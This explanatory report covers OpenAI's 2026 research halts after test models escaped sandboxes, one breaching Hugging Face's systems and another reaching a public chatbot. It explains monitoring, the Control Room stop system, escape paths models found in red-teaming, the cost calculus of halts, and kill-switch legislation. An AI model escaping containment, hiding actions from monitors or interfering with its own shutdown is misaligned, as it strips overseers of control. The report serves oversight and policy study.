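OpenAI halted parts of its most advanced research several times between July and October 2026, once for two weeks and once for 11 days. These were software halts, so restarting the programs should have taken minutes or hours. OpenAI spent the rest of the time finding out what had gone wrong, rebuilding the environments in which the models ran, and checking that it was safe to continue. OpenAI published much of the sequence of events itself, so these are the best-documented deliberate halts at a leading AI company.

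Security failures and a new model's abilities prompted the pauses. In July, models under test escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" hacking abilities. A less serious escape followed in September.

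### What stopped and what kept running

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced both steps on 18 August but gave no dates for the two-week pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, puts its start in late July, so it probably ended before the public heard of it.

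OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the company's report as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a model to produce output.

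| When | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Use of the most capable models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet | Other research; products | Job by job, over several weeks |
| Two weeks from late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research; products | Smaller-scale training resumed under stricter controls |
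| From 7 August | Internal Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Astra work that did | Job by job |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI restarted it, but still held back some smaller experimental runs |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models | OpenAI closed the gap and tested the system further |

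OpenAI describes the largest run as "planned" in one statement and says in another that it "restarted" the run, so it is unclear whether training had begun before the hold. If it had not, the hold delayed the run without destroying any work.

On the September pause, Kahn quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI as writing that "all inference for our most capable models" remained stopped. This probably referred to internal use, because 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the public service kept running.

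### Clearing each job to restart

OpenAI lifted the July stop in stages. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, then examined each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. On 18 August, about four weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to stricter environments, although some of the Astra work had stopped only on 7 August.

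Jobs that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation. Engineers rearranged networks so that breaking into a single program or supporting service would not open a route to the internet. They also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights and began testing the barriers with simulated attacks.

Research on safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) moved to the new environments first. OpenAI was also using smaller training runs and evaluations to gather the evidence it wanted before starting the largest run. Halting all research could therefore have created a circular dependency similar to those in Meta's data centres, because OpenAI would have needed evidence about its models before restarting them, and some of that evidence comes only from running them.

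A faster reboot would have made almost no difference to the length of these pauses. Meta restarted a job with 98,000 accelerators in about ten minutes, and a two-week pause lasts about 2,000 times as long. The checking counts towards total outage time, not restoration time, but the operator isn't free to cut it short, because it would then be restarting without the evidence the checks were meant to provide.

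The September escape showed that the first round of checks had missed something. OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the training was safe enough to run. The safety case relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet, and on monitoring to detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the escape, but the network restrictions failed about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

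OpenAI then decided to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out more red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the security measures that followed. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), engineers blocked the September route in two independent layers. Research jobs now run inside a sandbox and a virtual machine, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

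OpenAI used its strongest models to attack these defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks among the things the models found. Engineers would have struggled to find all of these by reviewing the design alone, which helps explain why the checks took so long. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company said on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The pause had ended three weeks earlier.

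#### A run that did not resume

OpenAI will not restart the run that escaped in September. 北京商报 reports that the company decided to begin a new run with more alignment measures, even though the old one already penalised this kind of escape.

This can cost far more than losing the work since the last checkpoint. A checkpoint saves whatever the model has learned, including any unwanted behaviour, so it is of little use to a developer who no longer trusts the training that produced it. In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, a sudden halt destroyed $83,000 of work on average. Throwing away ten days of that run would cost $72 million. OpenAI would probably have kept the model as it was before reinforcement learning began, so it would not necessarily have to repeat the original pretraining.

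#### Rules for future restarts

OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases. Preparing these documents adds work before every run, but could shorten a later pause because staff could start by examining the assumption that had failed.

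The November rules also require a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence does not meet its standard.

### From an alert to a halt

Since August, OpenAI's rules have favoured stopping when staff are unsure. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

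This rule will sometimes stop harmless work, so it is affordable only if false alarms are short and fairly rare.

In September, stopping the run took much longer than 30 minutes. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a system that should have shut the run down automatically had failed.

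OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, which stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It works at the point where a job asks a model for more output:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop.
2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. When the job next asks for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
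4. The software refuses the request.

Researchers therefore don't have to build a stop button into each program they write. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request from frontier research jobs until Control Room is restored. This makes it harder for a model to escape a halt by attacking the system that orders it, and OpenAI is extending the safeguard to its other research. But a fault in Control Room could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research at once, and thousands of blocked jobs might then cause a restart overload when it came back.

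The 35 seconds cover only the last step of a halt. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something worrying, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to clear it. In an uncertain case, an hour could therefore pass before someone gives the order. Clear cases should be faster, because the monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

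The figure also does not apply to ChatGPT. Control Room covers every job that runs a model in OpenAI's research systems, but customer-facing services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own arrangements for taking a model offline.

### The costs OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total, and the phrase covers both the engineering work and the time research was paused. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

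OpenAI's most precise figure is its estimate that the new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors, though the share varies widely between jobs. In August the system covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and all use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing this represents. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

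An illustration shows how this continuing expense compares with a pause. Suppose again that 60,000 of a run's 100,000 accelerators are generating attempts at tasks, and that OpenAI's monitoring covers all of them:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for one day | 20% of 60,000 accelerators, at $3 an hour | $864,000 |
| Monitoring for a 90-day run | 90 × $864,000 | $78 million |
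| Leaving the whole run idle for 11 days | 11 × $7.2 million | $79 million |

On these assumptions, monitoring one long run costs about as much as leaving all its accelerators idle for the length of the September pause. OpenAI's actual numbers could be very different, but the comparison suggests that the safeguards a company adds to restart may eventually cost more than the pause, especially if it keeps them for every later run.

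Monitoring can also interrupt customers' work. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that similar monitors in its products would occasionally stop legitimate tasks. ChatGPT users may have to review an action before the task continues, while tasks run by other companies' software through OpenAI's service stop altogether.

Outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the July breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The estimate excludes idle machines, staff time, delayed research and the new security work, so it is not the full cost of the pause. In the example above, even $15 million would pay for only about two days of idle time.

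How much idle time OpenAI paid for is unknown. It could have given some of the machines other work, and by September it seems to have had plenty of work for them. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for the newly released Astra was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Any research machines that could serve customers would have been valuable during the pause that began nine days later.

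### Whether the pauses show that halts are affordable

The second pause is the best evidence that OpenAI could afford to stop. By September the company knew what the first pause had cost, and the new escape was less serious than the July breach. OpenAI still paused work on its most capable models for 11 days. The first pause had not prevented a major launch, because the company released Astra between the two. It did not rule out further pauses.

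Days before OpenAI's August announcement, its close competitor Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. (北京商报 later reported that Anthropic had suspended some non-essential training after security incidents of its own.) OpenAI's pause suggests that the fear of losing a few weeks to a rival does not always prevent halts.

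But OpenAI chose what to stop, and it kept the parts of the business that bring in money running. Axios observed in August that neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI's customers kept their service, smaller training runs continued through much of the summer, and the company told reporters that product work was continuing. Altman, its chief executive, expected the pause to affect later models more than the next releases. A halt that included ChatGPT would have immediately cost OpenAI sales and disrupted customers.

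OpenAI also controlled the restart. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. This constrains the company, but its leaders can accept or reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee, so they could weigh the remaining risk against another week of delay. An outside authority might demand different evidence or take longer to examine it.

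The pause may have had benefits that an imposed halt would lack. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Keeping researchers and showing future investors that the company takes risks seriously could offset part of the cost.

The pauses therefore suggest only that a company with revenue from other products can afford to stop some of its leading research for about two weeks, under conditions it chooses, and recover. They are weak evidence about whether a company could do the same after halting all its work, or after a halt lasting months. They also provide little evidence about whether OpenAI would have stopped if the danger had come from a product that millions of people were using.

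The length of a pause is the hardest part of its cost to predict. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that a lab should pause until it meets a reasonable safety standard, not for a fixed period. The delay would then depend on the risk, so nobody could calculate the cost in advance. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. If verification takes longer as models become more capable, the same kind of halt will become more expensive even if the machines restart just as quickly.

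## How recovery costs bear on a decision to order a halt

People who can order a fast halt usually have to decide before they know whether the danger is real. A halt may prevent serious harm if it is, but a false alarm still means paying to stop the system and bring it back. The slower or more expensive the restart, the more reason they have to wait for stronger evidence or not act at all.

### The basic comparison

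On a simple view, a halt is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

A halt is justified when *p* is above *C*/*H*, where *p* is the probability of serious harm if the system keeps running, *C* is the cost of stopping and restoring the system, and *H* is the harm that a halt would avert.

The cost can be written as

*C* = *D* + *k*(*T* + *R*)

*D* covers damaged equipment and lost work. *T* is how long the halt lasts, *R* is the restoration time, and *k* is the cost of each hour out of service.

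Suppose an AI service costs its owner and customers $5 million for every hour it is down. An alarm goes off, and staff would need to stop the service for two hours to investigate. Restoring it would take another five hours, about as long as in London, and damage and lost work would come to $5 million. The halt would cost $40 million in total, $35 million for seven hours of downtime and $5 million for the damage and lost work. The five hours of restoration account for $25 million of that total.

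If the danger is real, a halt would avert $1 billion of harm. The 2025 cyber-attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost more than that, between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion, according to an estimate an MP gave in a debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). With these figures, the halt is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 4% chance of being genuine.

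### False alarms and slow restarts

The chance that an alarm is genuine depends heavily on how often the monitoring raises false alarms. Suppose a real danger arises on one day in 1,000, and the monitoring detects 90% of these dangers. In 100,000 days there would be 100 dangerous days and 90 genuine alarms. If the monitoring also raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe days, there would be 999 false alarms, so about 8.3% of all alarms would be genuine. With false alarms on 5% of the safe days, that share would fall to about 1.8%.

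The table keeps everything else in the example the same and changes the restoration time:

| Restoration time | Cost of the halt | Chance of real danger needed | Worthwhile with 1% false alarms? | Worthwhile with 5% false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $15.8 million | 1.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 hours | $40 million | 4% | Yes | No |
| 12 hours | $75 million | 7.5% | Yes | No |
| 72 hours | $375 million | 37.5% | No | No |

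With the better monitoring, a halt is worthwhile if restoration takes less than about 13.5 hours. With the worse monitoring, the limit is about half an hour. The slower an operator's restart, the more accurate its alarms need to be to justify a halt.

Restoration time matters much less when a halt is long. If the investigation took 19 days, five hours of restoration would make up about 1% of the time out of service. Even if the service came back instantly, the halt would cost $2.3 billion, which is more than the harm it could avert.

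### Waiting for better evidence

The person deciding can often wait. Suppose another hour of checks would establish whether the alarm is genuine, but if it is, a fifth of the harm would happen in that hour. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a five-hour restoration, the average net benefit is $43 million for halting immediately and $63 million for waiting. Waiting is better because it avoids a $40 million halt in the 92% of cases where the alarm is false.

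With a ten-minute restoration, the order reverses. Halting immediately is worth $67 million and waiting is worth $65 million. In general, waiting is better if the share of the harm that would happen during the wait is below

(1 − *p*)*C* / (*pH*)

That limit is 44% if restoration takes five hours and 18% if it takes ten minutes. High recovery costs can therefore delay a halt even when they don't prevent it.

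Real checks rarely give a definite answer after an hour. A misbehaving AI system might also use the time to hide evidence or interfere with the means of stopping it, which would make waiting much more dangerous than in this example. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing a serious alert is one way to keep the delay short.

### When one party pays and another is at risk

The example so far counts all costs and harms equally, whoever bears them. A company may pay for most of a halt but would suffer only a small part of the harm that the halt prevents. If the person deciding counts a share *a* of the cost and a share *b* of the harm, a halt is worthwhile to them only if the chance of real danger is above (*a*/*b*) × *C*/*H*.

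| Who decides | Share of the cost counted | Share of the harm counted | Chance of real danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| A company that pays the whole cost | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| A company whose customers bear half the cost | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| An official who will be blamed for any disaster | 10% | 100% | 0.4% |

After an alarm with an 8.3% chance of being genuine, the first and last of these people would order a halt and the two companies would not. The company that pays the whole cost would halt only if it expected to bear at least about half of the harm.

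An official may order too many halts because companies and their customers pay for them. An employee may instead order too few, because people are more likely to notice an unnecessary outage than a disaster that a halt prevented.

### What an hour is worth

The cost of an hour varies enormously with what stops. In the Uptime Institute's survey, only one in five data centre operators put the full cost of their latest major outage above $1 million. A halt at a leading AI company or a large cloud region could cost more than that in an hour:

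| What stops | Rough amount per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A training run with 100,000 accelerators | $0.3 million | Assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour |
| A business with a high-impact outage | $1.85 million | New Relic's survey average |
| All of Anthropic's sales | $7.7 million | Average revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
| AWS's northern Virginia region in October 2025 | $34 million to $45 million | Parametrix's estimate for US companies, spread over 14.5 hours |

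The Anthropic figure is based on revenue of $17 billion over 92 days, or about $185 million a day. Fortune reported the revenue from a securities filing in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

A halt would destroy much less value than this. Subscribers usually keep paying through a short outage, and many customers would run the same work later. Others would switch to a competitor, which would cost Anthropic money but preserve most of the benefit to society. Anthropic would also avoid some expenses, such as part of its electricity bill. If half of the revenue came from subscriptions and customers later made up half of the usage they missed, the loss would be about $1.9 million an hour, a quarter of the headline figure.

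Revenue also leaves out some losses. A hospital or bank that can't use a service may lose far more than the service's price, and some customers may not come back. A careful estimate would add up the losses of the people affected instead of starting from the provider's sales.

The table also suggests why a company would rather stop training than its products. For Anthropic, an hour without sales would put about 26 times as much money at risk as an idle hour of the example training run. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running through its 2026 pauses, although it has not said that lost sales were the reason.

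### A halt ordered by the US government

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Politicians have described the order differently. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu writes that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". Four days after the order, British MPs described it as a ban on access from abroad or by foreign nationals.

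In either case, the halt was in software and cut off access while the machines stayed on. Anthropic could have used the same chips for its other models, so restoring the service probably required little more than reopening access. Nearly all of the cost would have come from the 19 days without access.

Neither the company nor the government seems to have published that cost. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's total sales over 19 days would be $3.5 billion, but the actual loss must have been far smaller because other models stayed on sale and that rate includes later growth.

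The order shows that the US government will halt a leading commercial AI product when it sees a serious enough risk. It doesn't show how officials weighed the cost, most of which fell on Anthropic and its customers, including some abroad who had no say. Westminster Brief reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the withdrawal as a reason to worry about foreign decisions disrupting British public services.

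### The proposed US shutdown power

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such halts. It would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

Under the sponsor's draft of 13 July, the Secretary could issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. These incidents include:

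- interference by anyone or anything with a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- an AI system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could require the company to stop the system's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down.

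The draft also requires the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version. When the department writes its rules, the Secretary must consider the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The draft does not expressly repeat this duty for emergency orders, although disruption could affect whether an order counts as proportionate.

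A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its operating records. This keeps the cost of a mistaken halt down, because the company can reload the model without retraining it. To resume an interrupted training run, engineers would also need the rest of the checkpoint, which the draft doesn't mention.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would then have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore wait a week from the order for an answer. Anthropic's total sales over a week would average $1.3 billion. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

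Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher figure is about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue. A full halt would cost the company $46 million a day even on the lower estimate of $1.9 million an hour, so a fine alone might not persuade it to comply. The government could also seek a court order, which would be much harder to ignore.

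The draft doesn't provide for compensation or explain what a company has to do before it can restart. The lack of restart conditions could be expensive, because nobody can estimate the cost of a halt without knowing how it will end.

The bill would also not have covered the Hugging Face breach, one of the incidents that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to customers and incidents outside testing. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

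### Britain's proposed last-resort power

A British proposal would have gone further by allowing ministers to shut down whole data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026).

| | US draft bill | UK new clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | An AI system or access to it | An AI system or a whole data centre |
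| When it could act | After an incident has occurred | When it reasonably believes that an AI-related breach or failure poses a catastrophic risk |
| Duty to weigh disruption | Proportionate orders; a duty to consider infrastructure when making rules | None stated |
| Before restarting | No procedure | Incident reports and measures to prevent a repeat |
| Compensation | None | The High Court could order it |
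| Reporting | A report to Congress | A report to Parliament within seven days |

The British test would let ministers act before the worst harm occurred, but it would also make them more likely to act on a false alarm. Shutting down a data centre would also stop every other customer's work there, and the clause did not expressly require ministers to weigh that disruption. The clause's definition of catastrophic risk included large-scale disruption to essential services, which the shutdown itself could cause.

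In the Commons on 16 June 2026, Sobel said that any operator who received a direction could go straight to the High Court. The written clause is narrower. It gives a right to apply for relief, including compensation, over steps that ministers take to enforce the rules, such as closing premises or turning off systems themselves.

Sobel expected compliance to cost very little, because only a handful of data centres would need new equipment. He argued that one major AI-driven attack could cost far more than equipping all of them, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2026), the official record. This comparison leaves out the losses that an ordered shutdown would itself cause. He also cited a 2024 ransomware attack that disrupted more than 11,000 NHS outpatient appointments and directly cost at least £32.7 million. Much of the harm from such attacks comes from computers being unavailable,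 so an ordered shutdown could cause it too.

Sobel did not ask for a vote. The minister replied that the Bill already allowed the government to direct regulated organisations when a threat to their systems endangered national security, for example by requiring an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model". The minister described these powers as proportionate and mentioned the need for stability among regulated organisations, but did not discuss the cost of restarting a data centre.

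The idea returned in the House of Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment for an AI kill switch and data centre shutdowns. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported peers' calls for such emergency powers in September. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, meant to help it understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither account of the government's amendment mentions a power to shut down data centres.

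The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### What officials weighed in a simulated crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might approach a much larger shutdown. It ran the same two-hour exercise with four groups in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The 50 players took the roles of senior US national security officials advising the president, and 17 were current or former officials themselves.

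The exercise began with a huge cyber-attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players first wanted to know who was behind the attack. They considered preparing for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted China's help with containment if it was a rogue AI. These responses were incompatible, so knowing the cause was extremely valuable, as in the example of waiting for evidence.

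But the players did not want to delay every action. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. The prospect of further attacks also made them more willing to take disruptive action. In the model's terms, it increased the harm they expected a halt to avert.

All four groups doubted that the United States could shut down connected physical systems on a wide scale. They asked for ways to stop only the riskiest ones, with help from the companies that made and ran them. They also expected emergency measures to have significant social and economic side effects but did not know how large they would be. They wanted plans that would avoid catastrophic effects on the public, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care.

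Smith and colleagues record no discussion in the role-play of what it would cost to restart data centres. The players mostly worried about whether a shutdown would work and what people would lose while it lasted. Because this was only an exercise, nobody had to pay for a halt or live with the consequences of delay.

### Documented reluctance and inference

The cases contain plenty of evidence that halts are expensive, but very little that anyone refused to order one because of the cost of recovery:

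| Case | What happened | Was the cost of recovery a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer and autumn 2026 | It paused some of its leading research, despite "great cost and delays" | No, and it paused again in September |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | It did not pause its most capable models | No, it said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary |
| US government, June 2026 | It forced the withdrawal of two models | No |
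| UK government, June 2026 | It did not accept a new shutdown power | No, it said existing powers could deal with such threats |
| RAND's players, 2025 | They doubted that a wide shutdown was feasible | No, though they worried about wider side effects |
| Dutch data centre, July 2026 | Engineers began switching machines off half an hour after the hall reached 44°C | Google gave no reason for the timing |

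The Dutch case is the closest example of the hesitation the model predicts. The engineers may have held off because they knew how long a restart would take, but they may also have expected the cooling to return or needed time to decide which machines to stop.

The case that recovery costs make people reluctant to order a halt therefore rests mainly on inference. Restarting costs money, people usually consider costs, and those who decide often bear more of the cost than of the harm. Together these points make some reluctance likely, but they don't show how strong it is or whether recovery costs matter more than lost sales, competition or doubts about the alarm.

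The lack of documented refusals is also only weak evidence that none happened. Companies announce outages and sometimes pauses, but they have little reason to disclose that they considered a halt and rejected it. An operator could test the inference by recording every serious alarm, what staff expected a halt to cost, how long they took to decide and whether the alarm proved genuine.

### Making a halt cheaper to order

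#### Graduated halts

A partial halt can be worthwhile when a full one is not. Suppose that slowing the example service and disabling its riskiest functions would avert 60% of the harm for 10% of the cost. These measures would be worthwhile if the chance of real danger were at least 0.7%, compared with 4% for a full halt. They would meet that threshold even with the worse monitoring, and staff could still stop the whole service if the evidence of danger grew stronger.

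The limited step still has to contain the danger. A system that can copy itself elsewhere may need only a little time or access to do so. Partial halts can also affect more than intended, as in London, where losing one zone disrupted services in the other two. Moving customers to an earlier model is quick only if the operator has kept that model, and enough machines to run it, ready.

#### Rehearsed restarts

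Practice can shorten restoration, although it's hard to measure by how much. Cloudflare's second cold start in Portland was several times as fast as its first, but the damage was also less complicated. In the example, cutting restoration from 12 hours to five would save $35 million per halt. That would justify spending up to $140 million a year on preparation if there were about four halts a year, the number expected with 1% false alarms, but only $3.5 million a year if there were one halt a decade.

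The British clause would have required regular emergency exercises, but their stated purpose was to check that operators could receive and carry out a shutdown order. An exercise that ended with the shutdown would miss most of the problems that Meta and Cloudflare found when they brought systems back.

#### Compensation

Compensation can bring a company's decision closer to the one that would be best for everyone. The company that pays the full $40 million but suffers only a tenth of the harm needs a 40% chance of real danger before it will halt. If the government covered 80% of its costs, that threshold would fall to 8%, so an alarm with an 8.3% chance of being genuine would be just enough for it to halt.

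Compensating companies for a halt with public money moves the cost to taxpayers without reducing it. It could also reward a company whose own carelessness caused the emergency. Paying only for false alarms, or only when the company had met agreed safety standards, would reduce that problem. Officials might still hesitate to order a halt if the payments came out of their own department's budget.

#### Triggers agreed in advance

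Companies and governments can also decide beforehand what evidence will lead to a halt. This saves time and protects the employee who gives the order, because following an agreed rule is easier to defend than making a personal judgement. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works this way.

A trigger that requires 10 deaths or $100 million of damage can still come too late, because the halt can prevent only later harm. The other triggers in the US draft, such as an AI system concealing its actions from monitoring, could allow an earlier response, but they depend on someone detecting the behaviour. No list will cover every danger, so staff also need the authority to act when something unexpected happens.

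### Halting too often

If halts become cheap, people may order too many of them. Cutting restoration from five hours to ten minutes makes it worthwhile to respond to the less accurate alarms, with about 55 false alarms for every genuine one. The service would stop between 18 and 19 times a year, at a total cost of about $294 million, to avert an average of $329 million of harm. This small gain would disappear if the halts cost customers slightly more than expected.

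Frequent false alarms can also weaken the response to real ones. Staff may start to dismiss alerts or look for ways around a control that keeps interrupting their work. An attacker who learned how to trigger the alarm could shut the service down at will.

The risk of overuse is greatest when the person ordering the halt bears little of the cost. The British clause included reports to Parliament and court review to limit this risk. The US draft requires a report to Congress and a finding that an incident has already occurred. A government could also publish how many of its orders turned out to be unnecessary, to make overuse easier to see.

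A reliable off switch may also encourage companies to use AI in riskier places. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports the US bill partly for this reason. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, he argues that developers who can shut down their systems will release them faster and sell them in "higher-stakes markets". If he is right, halts will become more disruptive, because more hospitals, banks and utilities will depend on the systems that governments might need to stop.

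### Restarting the original problem

Automatic restart shortens restoration, but it can bring back whatever caused the halt. Management software normally restarts any program that has stopped, which is useful after a power cut. After a deliberate halt, it could return a misbehaving AI agent to the same task, with the same passwords and network access. Reloading a checkpoint could also bring back the unwanted behaviour if the model had learned it before the checkpoint was saved.

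Suppose the example service restarts automatically before staff have found the cause of the alarm. If there is an 8.3% chance that the danger is real and a 30% chance that a restart would revive it in full, the expected harm from restarting is about $25 million. Three more hours of checks would cost $15 million, so they would be worthwhile if they could reliably prevent a repeat. If the chance of real danger were only 1.8%, the expected harm would be about $5 million, less than the cost of the checks.

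Staff can restore power, networks, storage and unrelated services as fast as is safe while keeping the suspect program off and its passwords cancelled. The checks then delay only the customers who need that program. The operator has to mark the program as deliberately stopped in a record that survives the restart, so that the management software doesn't treat it as a failed job.
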